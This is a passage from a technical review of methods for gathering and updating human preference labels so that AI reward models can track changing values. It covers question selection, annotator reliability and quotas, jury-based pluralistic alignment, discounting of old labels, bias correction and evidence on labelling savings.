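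1. Sort the features of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. A statistical test from the team's earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), detects which features the demonstrations neglected. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature matters at all, and the majority decides.
2. Set the prior, which is the robot's belief about the weights before it asks anything. The prior keeps the demonstrated estimates for well-taught features. For poorly taught ones it is flat, so no weight starts out more likely than another. For irrelevant ones it sits near zero, more tightly the more lopsided the vote was.
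3. Choose the pair of recordings whose comparison has the largest expected information gain.
4. Tell the person which poorly taught feature the robot is unsure about, and ask them to focus on it when choosing.
5. Update the belief with the answer and return to step 3.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. If $Q$ is a question, $q$ the person's answer and $H$ the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, the method picks

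$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\Big(H(w)-\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(w\mid q,Q)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the current uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer. Suppose a developer thinks the weight on tact is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and already knows every other weight. Learning the weight on tact for certain would remove one bit of uncertainty.

| Difference between the answers | Chance of choosing the more tactful answer, if the weight is 0 or 2 | Information gain |
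|---|---|---|
| None on tact | Not applicable | 0 bits |
| 1 point on tact, nothing else | 50% or 88% | 0.13 bits |
| 1 point on tact, but the blunter answer leads by 4 on other things | 2% or 12% | 0.03 bits |
| 3 points on tact, nothing else | 50% or 99.8% | 0.30 bits |

The best question is one where the two possible weights lead to very different choices. The prior is flat only for poorly taught features, so maximising the gain favours pairs that differ on those features.

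Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, each with four relevant features and four distractors, and left one or two of the relevant features poorly taught. They mainly compared the sorted prior with standard active learning, which also maximises information gain but starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the sorted prior earned 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, when the robot had learned little about either its distance from a person or whether the utensil it carried pointed at them. A version that only pushed irrelevant features towards zero gained less, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly taught features.

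In a study with 12 people, the sorted prior and the instruction to focus each improved what the robot learned from ten questions, and together they helped more than either alone. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had told participants the robot's intended goals and given the method the correct sorting. The study therefore shows that people can efficiently convey goals they have been given, which is easier than revealing their own values.

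Focusing attention hides trade-offs between features. Someone who looks only at the bystander shows which distance they prefer, but not how much extra risk to the laptop they would accept for it. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with the instruction peaked after a few questions and then declined. The estimated weight on the neglected feature kept growing, the others shrank because the total size of the weights was limited, and no answers corrected the imbalance. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

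Sorting errors also affect which questions the method asks. If it classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and has to ask more questions to recover it. With human values, the more dangerous error would be to class a value as irrelevant. The language model was told to mark a feature as irrelevant if its importance was unclear, and to judge by what a typical person would expect. This is sensible for bananas and soup cans on a table, but the same instructions could easily lead it to mark a value as irrelevant when it matters greatly to a minority. The prior would then hold that value's weight near zero, and the method would ask few questions about it. For values, it seems safer to use only the other two categories. A less flat prior would also suit a weight that may have drifted, since last year's estimate is usually still somewhat informative.

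### D-optimal design

Information gain requires a full probability distribution over the weights. D-optimal design, an older method from statistics, needs only the information matrix. If comparison $i$ has score differences $d_i$, written as a column with one entry per dimension, the matrix is

$$M=\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$. A D-optimal design consists of the comparisons that maximize $\det M$ and therefore minimize this volume.

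With two weights, the ellipsoid is an ellipse. Suppose the weights are for honesty and tact, and a developer has 100 labels. In some pairs, one answer is a point better on both values. In others, one answer is a point more honest and the other is a point more tactful. Other known differences keep the answers in every pair evenly matched, so $P(1-P)$ is 0.25.

| One answer better on both | Honesty against tact | $\det M$ | Standard error of each weight |
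|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 0 pairs | 0 | Unlimited |
| 90 pairs | 10 pairs | 225 | 0.33 |
| 50 pairs | 50 pairs | 625 | 0.20 |

If one answer is always better on both, we can learn only the sum of the two weights from the labels, and the ellipse is infinitely long. With ten trade-offs, the ellipse is finite but still three times as long as it is wide. The even split makes it a circle and is D-optimal. Random sampling from a chatbot may well be closer to the 90/10 split, because good answers tend to be better in several ways at once.

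*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of this idea to collecting preferences, and extended it to questions where people rank several answers. The paper proves that maximising the determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty about any question in the pool. However large the pool, the best design never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different questions for $d$ weights, which is 3 for two weights and 1,275 for fifty. The paper also describes a case where uniform sampling does badly because only one question measures a certain feature. If that question is one of 1,000 and the other 999 all measure one other feature, 500 random labels will include it 0.5 times on average, while a D-optimal design will include it about 250 times.

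D-optimality treats all the weights alike, whereas a dynamic sampling scheme treats some as more important. The inverse of $M$ contains the variance of each weight, so the developer can multiply those variances by the squared importances and choose the comparisons that minimise the total. The allocation formula minimises the same total error, but here one comparison can count towards several weights, so the developer could choose comparisons directly without first assigning a number of labels to each dimension.

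Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design looks only at how uncertain an estimate is and ignores where it lies. Suppose that answer A's estimated lead is 3 in one pair, give or take 1.5, and 0.2 in another, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but it already shows that people prefer A. In the second pair, either answer could be the favourite. Their simple rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

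$$\text{margin of error}-|\text{estimated lead}|,$$

which is −1.5 for the pair with the clear favourite and 0.4 for the near-tie.

They also derive a design that adapts to the difficulty of the case. It minimises the largest ratio of uncertainty to true lead, estimating the leads as labels arrive, so the number of labels needed depends on how many leads are small. Suppose a developer wants to know the signs of 50 separate weights, of which 49 equal 1 and one equals 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on uncertainty needs about 50/0.1² = 5,000 labels, because it keeps sampling weights whose signs are already settled. The adaptive design needs about 50 + 1/0.1² = 150.

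Zhao and Jun's rule can miss drift in values because it is designed to find which answer people prefer. A weight can fall from 1.2 to 0.6 without reversing that preference for most pairs, and the rule would stop asking about those pairs. A scheme that uses this efficient rule therefore still needs a floor. Near-ties are also hard on annotators. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who went back and forth between two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often.

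All these methods work best if the developer can recalculate after every label, but real labelling happens in batches. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) presents a method designed for limited recalculation, though its aim is to find the best AI model for each prompt. The loss from batching may be small. In a simulation in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), choosing 50 comparisons at a time raised the error in the weights by about 3% and cut the computing time from 1,001 seconds to 28.

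### What to ask about each pair

The same two answers can support quite different questions, and the wording decides whether a label bears on a weight or on a score.

| Question | What the label bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer do you prefer overall? | All the weights together | Many possible explanations for one choice |
| Which answer is more tactful? | The scores on tact | No evidence of how much tact matters |
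| Judging by tact alone, which do you prefer? | Whether people want more tact or less | Little evidence about trade-offs |
| Several named dimensions, then an overall choice | Scores and weights | One general impression can colour every answer |

Asking which answer is more tactful scores the answers on tact but doesn't measure how much weight people give to tact, so a developer who asked nothing else would learn nothing about drift. Such questions are still useful for scoring the answers that people then compare overall. The robot experiments with toast suggest that asking several of them at once takes less time per label. If different people supply the scores and the overall choices, one person's general liking for an answer can't influence both.

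Choices on a named dimension also depend on how the dimension is worded. "Respectful" could mean formal to one annotator and warm to another. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project that collected preferences under stated criteria, discarded 23% of its samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific.

A compromise that takes less effort is to ask for an overall choice and a reason. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators ticked whether the response they chose was more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better in some other way. In Community Alignment, 44% of the labels come with a written explanation. A reason narrows down what decided the choice, but it covers only the chosen response's advantages. Someone who ticks "more accurate" may also have noticed that the answer was rude and accepted that, but the reason leaves out this trade-off, which is the evidence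 needed to track tact.

Developers could also ask for ratings instead of choices. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, people used the same five-point scale very differently. Individuals' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise choices produced closer agreement, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that they lose differences between people that ratings preserve. For tracking drift, pairwise choices seem the safer default, since a change in how people use the rating scale could look like a change in their values.

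### Reliable and informative annotators

Some annotators answer more carefully than others, or know more about the subject. The usual model gives each person a reliability $\beta$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the higher-reward answer more consistently. A label's information about a weight is $\beta^2P(1-P)d^2$, where $d$ is the difference in scores.

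When two answers have nearly equal rewards, an annotator with $\beta = 2$ provides four times as much information as one with $\beta = 1$. But if the rewards differ by 3, the less reliable annotator provides 4.6 times as much as the more reliable one. The more reliable annotator will almost certainly pick the better answer, so their choice reveals little about how much better it is. The less reliable annotator sometimes picks the worse answer, and how often they do so helps to estimate the difference. Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, which confirms an experimental finding in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023).

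Reliability can vary by topic, so a person may judge answers about music well but answers about economics poorly. One method therefore chooses the comparison and the annotator together. For each available pair, it calculates how much the label would increase the determinant of the information matrix. It collects the label with the largest increase, updates the weights and repeats. In theory and in simulation, this gives more precise weights than choosing only the comparisons or only the annotators. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) similarly found that a simulated system learned more when it could choose whom to ask than when the person was picked at random.

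In practice, the developer has to estimate reliability from earlier labels. For a test on PRISM, Liu and colleagues sorted annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, then estimated a reliability for each combination. In simulations, the method tolerated moderate errors in these estimates. But the simulated annotators all had the same weights and differed only in how consistently they followed them, so the simulations didn't include people who disagree about values.

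If most annotators share Ana's values, the estimated reward will be close to hers. It favours answer A in the e-book question by 1.0, but Ben chooses A only 18% of the time, so the reliability that fits his choices is −1.5. The model doesn't allow negative values, so on questions like this one it estimates his reliability as zero, the same as for someone who picks at random. The method then treats his labels as having no information and stops asking him. Yet Ben is more consistent than Ana, since he gives his usual answer 82% of the time and she gives hers 73% of the time.

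### Keeping the range of values wide

Ordinary quality control can have the same effect without any active selection. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that relying on the standard statistics for agreement between annotators gives developers a reason to remove people who differ from the rest. *Omni-Reward*, whose labels came from a small group of PhD students, discarded a further 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus, and reported substantial agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect). The paper argues that stated criteria limit the influence of culture and individual interpretation. Limiting that influence is reasonable when annotators are judging which answer better meets a criterion, but a scheme for tracking values has to measure differences between cultures and individuals.

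Careful thought can even reduce agreement. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) encouraged some annotators to draw on their own experience when rating harm on a five-point scale. Their ratings varied more than a comparison group's on 20 of 30 items, and agreement fell from 0.111 to 0.066 on the same alpha measure. Both figures are very low, partly because the study chose its material to bring out differences. Keeping only high-agreement items would have discarded much of what the exercise was meant to collect.

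A fairer test of reliability compares people with themselves. Someone who gives the same answer to a repeated question, passes attention checks and doesn't rush is probably taking the work seriously, whatever their values. But these checks can still remove some groups more than others. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for finishing too fast or failing attention checks or other quality tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recruits are over 65, and the checks remove 40% of them but only 20% of everyone else. The share of older people then falls from 10% to 7.7%. Developers should therefore compare the people they removed with the people they kept.

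Quotas prevent this kind of loss. The developer fixes the number of labels from each group in advance and selects for reliability or information only within groups. If a check removes many older annotators, the developer recruits other older people to replace them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends planning the annotator pool like a survey sample, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues balanced theirs by age, gender and ethnicity in each of five countries.

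Quotas can also give a small group more labels than its share of the population. If a group that makes up 10% of the population supplies 250 of 500 labels instead of 50, its own weights become much more precise. But after the developer reweights the groups to their true shares, the population average is only about as precise as it would be with 305 labels from a proportional sample. That loss of precision may be acceptable when the group has unusually strong views on the dimension.

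Demographic quotas don't guarantee a wide range of values. The survey behind Community Alignment found people with very different preferences within each country, and two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can disagree widely. A developer could ask a few questions about values at recruitment and set quotas on the answers too. It should also estimate weights separately for each group, or for each person where there are enough labels. Ben's choices then count as evidence that his priorities differ, and he becomes a good person to ask about directness.

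## Updating the model from partial and dated answers

After a round, the developer has an uneven set of labels. In the earlier example with a floor of 20, confidentiality gets 135 new labels and brevity gets 20. Some older labels still on file no longer reflect what people want. The developer also picked most of the questions deliberately, so they don't resemble a random sample of what users ask. A reward model trained on all the labels as if they were one random sample collected today would reproduce these distortions.

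### A jury of personal reward models

The most complete design for this problem is Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, which Freedman built to prevent value lock-in. Lock-in happens when an AI system keeps applying the values of the period in which it was trained. She imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, had succeeded in building AI and aligned it to mid-century values. If that system were widely used, it would keep enforcing values we now find repressive. Developers could retrain from scratch whenever values change, but they will postpone or skip retraining if it costs too much, so her pipeline does the expensive part only once.

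1. Run a large first survey and learn from it a set of shared axes (by low-rank factorization) and each annotator's weights on them. A personal reward model is then just a short list of numbers.
2. When a user asks something, have a language model write several different candidate answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees.
3. Some years later, put a small subset of the original questions to new participants. Keep the axes fixed and fit only the newcomers' weights, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The newcomers then join the jury pool.

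In step 3, the answers change because different jurors choose among the candidates, while the language model stays the same. Anyone can inspect how each juror voted. The drawback is that every reply requires writing and scoring several candidates.

Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Near-copies of a candidate don't affect the outcome under this rule. That matters because language models tend to write several versions of the same answer, which would otherwise split the vote of the jurors who like it.

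Her proof of concept uses simulated people and skips the learning in step 1. She set the axes to the six moral foundations of the MFQ-2 and made up weights for annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with two groups per century. Each annotator made 20 comparisons between answers to questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy. An AI model wrote the answers, and two fresh copies of it scored each answer on the six foundations.

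On new questions, the fitted weights ordered answer pairs the same way as the true weights 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Guessing would achieve 50%. Twenty comparisons are therefore enough to predict most of a person's choices if those choices depend on these six axes, as the simulated ones did by construction.

Juries of 30 then voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The 16th-century jury chose an answer that opposed giving women the same rights as men. The 20th-century jury chose one that would extend the vote to women in orderly steps, in return for their war work, and the 21st-century jury chose equal rights without conditions. Freedman acknowledges that such results largely follow from the weights she specified.

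In the mixed jury, with ten members from each century, instant runoff most often elected the 16th-century answer, while Borda count, which awards points for every rank, most often elected the 20th-century one. The 16th-century jurors mostly agreed (an average rank correlation of 0.74), but the 20th-century jurors were divided (0.08), which probably helped the older jurors win under instant runoff. If a developer adds new jurors without removing old ones, the old ones may still decide the outcome.

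The questions in step 3 also have to cover the values that have changed. For the test, an AI generated questions and Freedman filtered them by hand, looking for topics on which she expected answers to differ between centuries. Such topics are much easier to identify in hindsight than while the changes are still under way. She leaves choosing questions by information gain to future work.

### How far the jury can lag behind

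Freedman uses a sliding window to replace outdated jurors. Each round adds $N$ new jurors, and jurors leave after $\omega$ rounds. She proves a limit on how far such a jury can be from the current population.

Doubling all of a person's weights doesn't change how they rank answers, so she represents each person by the direction of their weights, which is a point on a sphere of radius 1. The tracking error is the average distance the jury's points would have to move to match the population's. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per round, then

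$$\text{tracking error}\;\le\;\text{estimation}\;+\;\text{sampling}\;+\;\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The estimation term is the average distance between a juror's fitted direction and their true one. Collecting more comparisons from each juror reduces it, but adding jurors does not. The sampling term is the error from representing a population with a limited number of jurors, and it shrinks as the jury grows.

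The last term is staleness. Jurors recruited $j$ rounds ago come from a population that was at most $j\delta$ away from today's. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.02, a turn of about one degree per round. With a window of 5, the five groups of jurors are at most 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 out of date, so the average is at most 0.04. With a window of 11, the average is at most 0.10.

At 50 new jurors a round, the longer window also samples more people, 550 instead of 250. But with six axes, the sampling error in Freedman's analysis falls only with about the fifth root of the number of jurors, so 2.2 times as many jurors reduce it by about 15%. If that rate is accurate, the longer window is worth its extra 0.06 of staleness only if the sampling error was above 0.4 to begin with. For a jury of this size, recruiting more people per round looks better than keeping old jurors longer.

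The bound requires a value for $\delta$, which developers rarely know. It also measures how well the jury represents the population but doesn't show whether the jury elects the right answer, since a small tracking error could still change the winner in a close vote.

### Cutting off old labels or fading them out

A window gives a label full influence until the day it expires. The alternative is to reduce its influence gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They multiply each label's contribution to the training loss by

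$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where $T$ is the current time step, $t$ is the step when the person gave the label, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its influence about every 13.5 steps.

If labels arrive steadily, every discount rate $\gamma$ has a matching window of length $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 39 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$. Both methods then use labels with an average age of 19 steps and have about the same statistical precision, so the choice between them hardly matters under slow, steady drift.

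The treatment of old labels matters more after a faster change. In one simulation by Son and colleagues, preferences were stable for 33 steps, shifted over the next 33, and were stable again until step 100. A window of 33 steps worked best because it covered only the final stable period. A window of 10 eventually did about as well but trained more slowly because it used so few labels. Longer windows lowered accuracy by including labels that contradicted the current preferences. Discounting older labels was less sensitive to the exact setting, with accuracy above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. At higher values, the results approached those of ordinary DPO.

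A window is better if the developer knows when opinion changed, for instance after a court ruling, and can start the window there. Discounting is safer when the date is unknown, but it never removes the old labels completely. Twenty steps after a sudden reversal, labels from before it can still hold 36% of the total weight at $\gamma = 0.95$. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 almost eliminates their weight, but leaves the developer with only about three steps' worth of labels.

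Son and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, on survey opinions that shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted the final opinions with an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt did not help much. In tests where an abrupt change reversed most labels shortly before the end, discounting's advantage reached 20 points. Discounting did no harm when preferences had not changed.

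These are encouraging results, but all the drift was artificial. The abrupt changes, for example, came from switching between two sets of scores produced by AI reward models. In one set of experiments, the researchers also calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a real developer wouldn't have. Their theory has a similar requirement. It sets

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $B$ is an upper limit on the total distance they travel over $T$ steps. In the simulation with 100 steps, eight weights travelled a distance of about 3.1, so the formula gives 0.94, well within the range that worked. Outside a simulation, $B$ is as hard to estimate as the drift rates in the allocation formula.

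### Forgetting one value at a time

Both methods discount labels by age alone, which works badly with selective collection. If the developer has stopped asking about brevity because people's views on it seem stable, all the labels on brevity will be old, and a window will eventually delete them. The penalty on large weights then pulls the weight on brevity to zero, and the model behaves as if people had stopped caring about it.

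*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) calculates how much uncertainty is added by using a single forgetting rate for every weight. Suppose $s$ out of $d$ weights have changed and the developer knows all $d$ weights about equally well. Discounting everything creates $d/s$ times as much uncertainty as discounting only the weights that changed. If 5 of 50 values have drifted, discounting everything creates ten times as much uncertainty, and the developer has to buy labels to relearn 45 weights that had not changed.

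Their own system picks one of four chatbot answers to show a person and then receives that person's rating of it. It keeps a matrix, $A^{-1}$, of how uncertain it is about each combination of features. Ordinarily, every rating reduces the uncertainty. But if the prediction error is larger than that person's recent average, the system adds some uncertainty back:

$$A^{-1}\leftarrow A^{-1}+\eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\,g\,g^{\top}.$$

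Here $g$ describes the features of the answer, $r$ is the actual rating, $\hat r$ is the predicted one, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The increase affects only the combination of features involved in the mistake. If someone who used to like concise answers now wants detail, the system will make errors on answers that differ in length, but it keeps what it has learned about their interest in accuracy.

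They tested this on PRISM by reversing the ratings of half the participants. The system's choices earned an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 without the added uncertainty, 0.560 for the best sliding window and 0.542 for choosing at random. Without the reversal, it did about as well as always picking the answer with the highest predicted rating.

The experiment doesn't quite test the theory, because it reversed the affected people's tastes entirely rather than along just a few dimensions. The windows were also at a disadvantage, since even the longest held only 1,000 interactions for a dataset of 1,500 people, less than one per person.

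*Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020), an engineering paper on the same problem, describes a rule that discounts old data only in directions where enough new information arrives. A value that nobody asks about therefore keeps all its precision. This prevents needless forgetting, but it can leave the developer overconfident about a value that has drifted unobserved. The allocation formula's method instead adds each value's own drift variance every round, so an unasked value loses precision according to how much it is expected to drift. Suppose the weights on accuracy and brevity both start with a precision of 100, and their drift variances are 0.0001 and 0.002 a round. After five rounds without labels, the precision falls to about 95 for accuracy and 50 for brevity.

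| Rule | Precision for accuracy | Precision for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Discount everything by 0.9 a round | 59 | 59 |
| Discount only where new labels arrive | 100 | 100 |
| Add each value's own drift variance | 95 | 50 |

The last rule is the most sensible if the drift rates are roughly right. If they aren't, the developer can use the kind of prediction errors that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy track to find where it has been too confident.

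### Correcting for how the questions were chosen

Selecting comparisons deliberately distorts averages more than it distorts weights. If the weighted sum accurately describes how people choose, a comparison is equally good evidence of how much they value tact whether the developer picked it at random or on purpose. But the weighted sum is an approximation, and developers also need averages, such as how often users prefer the more cautious answer. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) warns that a method that selects which examples to label may never arrive at the best predictor, even with unlimited labels.

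The standard correction is to divide each label by its probability of selection. Suppose a developer has 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve privacy. The developer labels each privacy conversation with probability 0.20 and each of the others with probability 0.02.

| | Privacy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Labels | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Labels favouring the cautious answer | 160 | 72 | 232 |
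| The same, divided by the probability | 800 | 3,600 | 4,400 |

In the raw labels, people prefer the cautious answer in 232 of 380 cases, or 61%. The corrected figure is 4,400 of 10,000, or 44%. A model trained on the raw labels could become too cautious in everyday conversations because the developer asked so often about privacy.

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that such weights add variance. Each label on an ordinary conversation now represents 50 conversations, so a few unusual answers can shift the result. By a common rule of thumb, these 380 labels are only about as good as 220 random ones for estimating the overall average, though they are still much better for learning about privacy.

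No correction can help if a value had zero probability of being asked about. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) proves that its corrected estimates are unbiased as long as every item had some chance of being selected. A rule of always asking about the highest-scoring value fails this condition. The paper's fix is to pick uniformly at random some of the time, which is another reason to reserve a random share of the budget. The developer also has to record the probabilities during the round, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

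Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting for selection bias improved linear regression, where every label affects the whole fit. For large neural networks, the correction was often useless or even harmful, because the bias can accidentally help a network generalise. A developer should apply the correction when fitting a few dozen weights or measuring a model's performance, but test whether it helps before using it to train a large reward model.

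### Adding cheap AI ratings without their bias

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine many cheap AI ratings with a few human ones in a way that removes the AI's bias from the average. The AI rates every item, people rate a random selection, and each item contributes

$$\Delta = G+(H-G)\,\frac{\xi}{\pi}.$$

Here $G$ is the AI's rating and $H$ is the human rating. $\xi$ is 1 if a person rated the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that a person would be asked to rate it. The estimate is the average of $\Delta$ over all items.

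Suppose an AI judge predicts that people will prefer the more tactful answer in 70% of 1,000 pairs. People then judge 100 of these pairs, picked at random. The AI's prediction for those 100 is 73%, but people prefer the tactful answer in only 61%. The AI is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 pairs is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is lower than the 61% from the human labels alone because the AI's prediction was 3 points higher for the 100 pairs than for the full 1,000, so the sample probably favoured tact slightly.

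The method saves money only if the AI is accurate enough. With $c_h$ and $c_g$ for the prices of a human and an AI rating, AI ratings selected this way help when

$$\text{mean squared error of the AI}<\frac{c_h}{c_h+c_g}\times\text{variance of the human ratings}.$$

When people split evenly between two answers, the variance is 0.25, and an AI judge that only names a winner must be right slightly more than 75% of the time to be worth using. If the judge's error is 0.10 and it costs a hundredth as much as a person, the best plan is to have people check about 8% of the items. This achieves the same precision as human labels alone at half the cost.

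A developer can do better still by having people check the AI more often where it tends to be wrong. The best such rule makes the probability of a human check proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error. If the expected squared error is 0.16 for questions about religion and 0.01 for questions about formatting, people should check the religion answers four times as often.

In a test on Chatbot Arena data, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. But the expensive ratings came from a larger AI model instead of people, and the cheap ones from a small model trained to imitate it. An AI judge will probably predict people's values less well than the small model predicted the larger one's ratings. In another test, where people had judged whether a document supported an answer, there was still a gain, but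 choosing which items to check was little better than checking at random.

Tracking drift requires new human answers every round. If the AI judge predicts 70% again next year, last year's correction of 12 points would produce 58% again, even if people's views had changed. The method also saves fewer human answers as people move away from the values the AI learned, because the AI's errors grow. It extends to logistic regression, so a developer can use it to estimate weights as well as averages.

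### Signs that the axes are out of date

All these corrections assume that the axes still cover what people care about. Freedman's bound does too, because it represents each person by the closest match that the fixed axes allow. If people begin to care about something else, the jury's tracking error can be small even though the jury doesn't represent the new concern.

Her witchcraft question happens to illustrate the problem. The simulated 20th-century jury most often chose an answer stating that magistrates have a duty to punish witches. The six axes can record how much jurors value authority and purity, but not whether they believe in witches. The 86% ranking agreement couldn't reveal this gap because the simulated jurors chose using the same six axes.

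With real people, a value missing from the list shows up as prediction error. Suppose the listed values give one answer a lead of 1 in every pair, so people choose it 73% of the time. Then people start to care whether an answer helps them think for themselves, which adds 2 to the lead in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half. They choose the first answer 95% of the time in half of the pairs and 27% in the rest, for an average of 61%. A model without the new value can only fit that average, so the estimated lead falls from 1 to 0.45, and people seem to care less about everything on the list.

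Tired annotators produce the same pattern, and unstable answers also raised prediction errors in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Repeating questions can separate these explanations. If random answering lowered the average to 61%, people would change their answer to a repeated question about 48% of the time. If an unlisted value lowered it, they would do so only about 24% of the time, because they would have a consistent reason that the model doesn't include. High error with stable answers is therefore a strong sign that a value is missing from the list.

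The developer should measure this error on the randomly chosen comparisons, because a change in the targeted questions could also raise it. A fall in accuracy from 73% to 61% is easy to detect with 500 labels a round. But if the new value matters in only one pair in ten, accuracy falls by about 1 point, too little to notice. Checking errors separately by topic and by group gives a better chance of detecting the new value.

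Once the prediction error has clearly risen, the developer needs a new list of dimensions, because refitting the weights can't add one. The badly predicted pairs are the best place to look for the missing value. The old labels may still be useful if the developer kept the text of the answers. An AI model can then score those answers on the new dimension, and the old choices will show whether people already cared about it.

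### Damage to other values

Freedman's approach does not change the language model, but a developer who wants the new values built into the reward model or the language model has to retrain that model. Training on labels that mostly concern confidentiality can make the model worse at judging tact. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities while learning new ones. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys three main kinds of remedy. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, limit how much training changes the parameters that earlier tasks depend on, or put new learning into separate modules.

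Mixing in old examples is the most direct protection, but with preferences it can also bring back the judgments the update is meant to replace. Chen and colleagues therefore stress that methods for updating a model's alignment can't treat all past data as equally reusable. A sensible mixture would include old labels on values that have stayed the same and leave out or give less weight to labels on values that have drifted.

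Before releasing an updated model, the developer can use the floor labels to check whether it predicts people's choices less well than the old one, provided those labels were kept out of the training data. Twenty labels on brevity are too few to show this for brevity alone. But if 40 of the 50 values are stable, their 800 labels together are enough to detect an overall drop in accuracy of more than a few percentage points.

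## How much labelling selection saves in practice

Estimates of the share of labels that active selection saves range from zero to 90%. The largest estimates come from experiments in which an AI model or a formula supplied the labels. There is less evidence from human labels, and it is mixed.

### Large savings with simulated annotators

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing which two answers to judge. Thirty open-weight language models from 12 families each answered about 60,000 prompts. A reward model predicted each answer's quality, with a margin of error, and a selection rule used those predictions to pick a pair of answers for each prompt. A large language model then scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average was labelled the better one. The team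 used these labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model.

The team designed two of the rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which both look for pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. The table shows the gain over the starting model for six of the nine methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team treats differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

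| How the method chose the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Large likely gap in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest possible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

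Models fine-tuned with 5,000 to 10,000 labels from either new rule beat those trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs, so selection cut the number of labels needed to at most a sixth. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected labels to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third. The older active rules, InfoMax and DTS, produced worse fine-tuned models than random choice did.

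DeltaQwen used no collected judgments. It always treated the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion, and it produced the best fine-tuned model. The benchmarks behind that column cover school mathematics, following instructions, factual accuracy and general answer quality. If a model can do this well on them without anyone's preferences, they mostly measure competence. A sixfold saving on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a developer could save as much on labels about privacy or tact.

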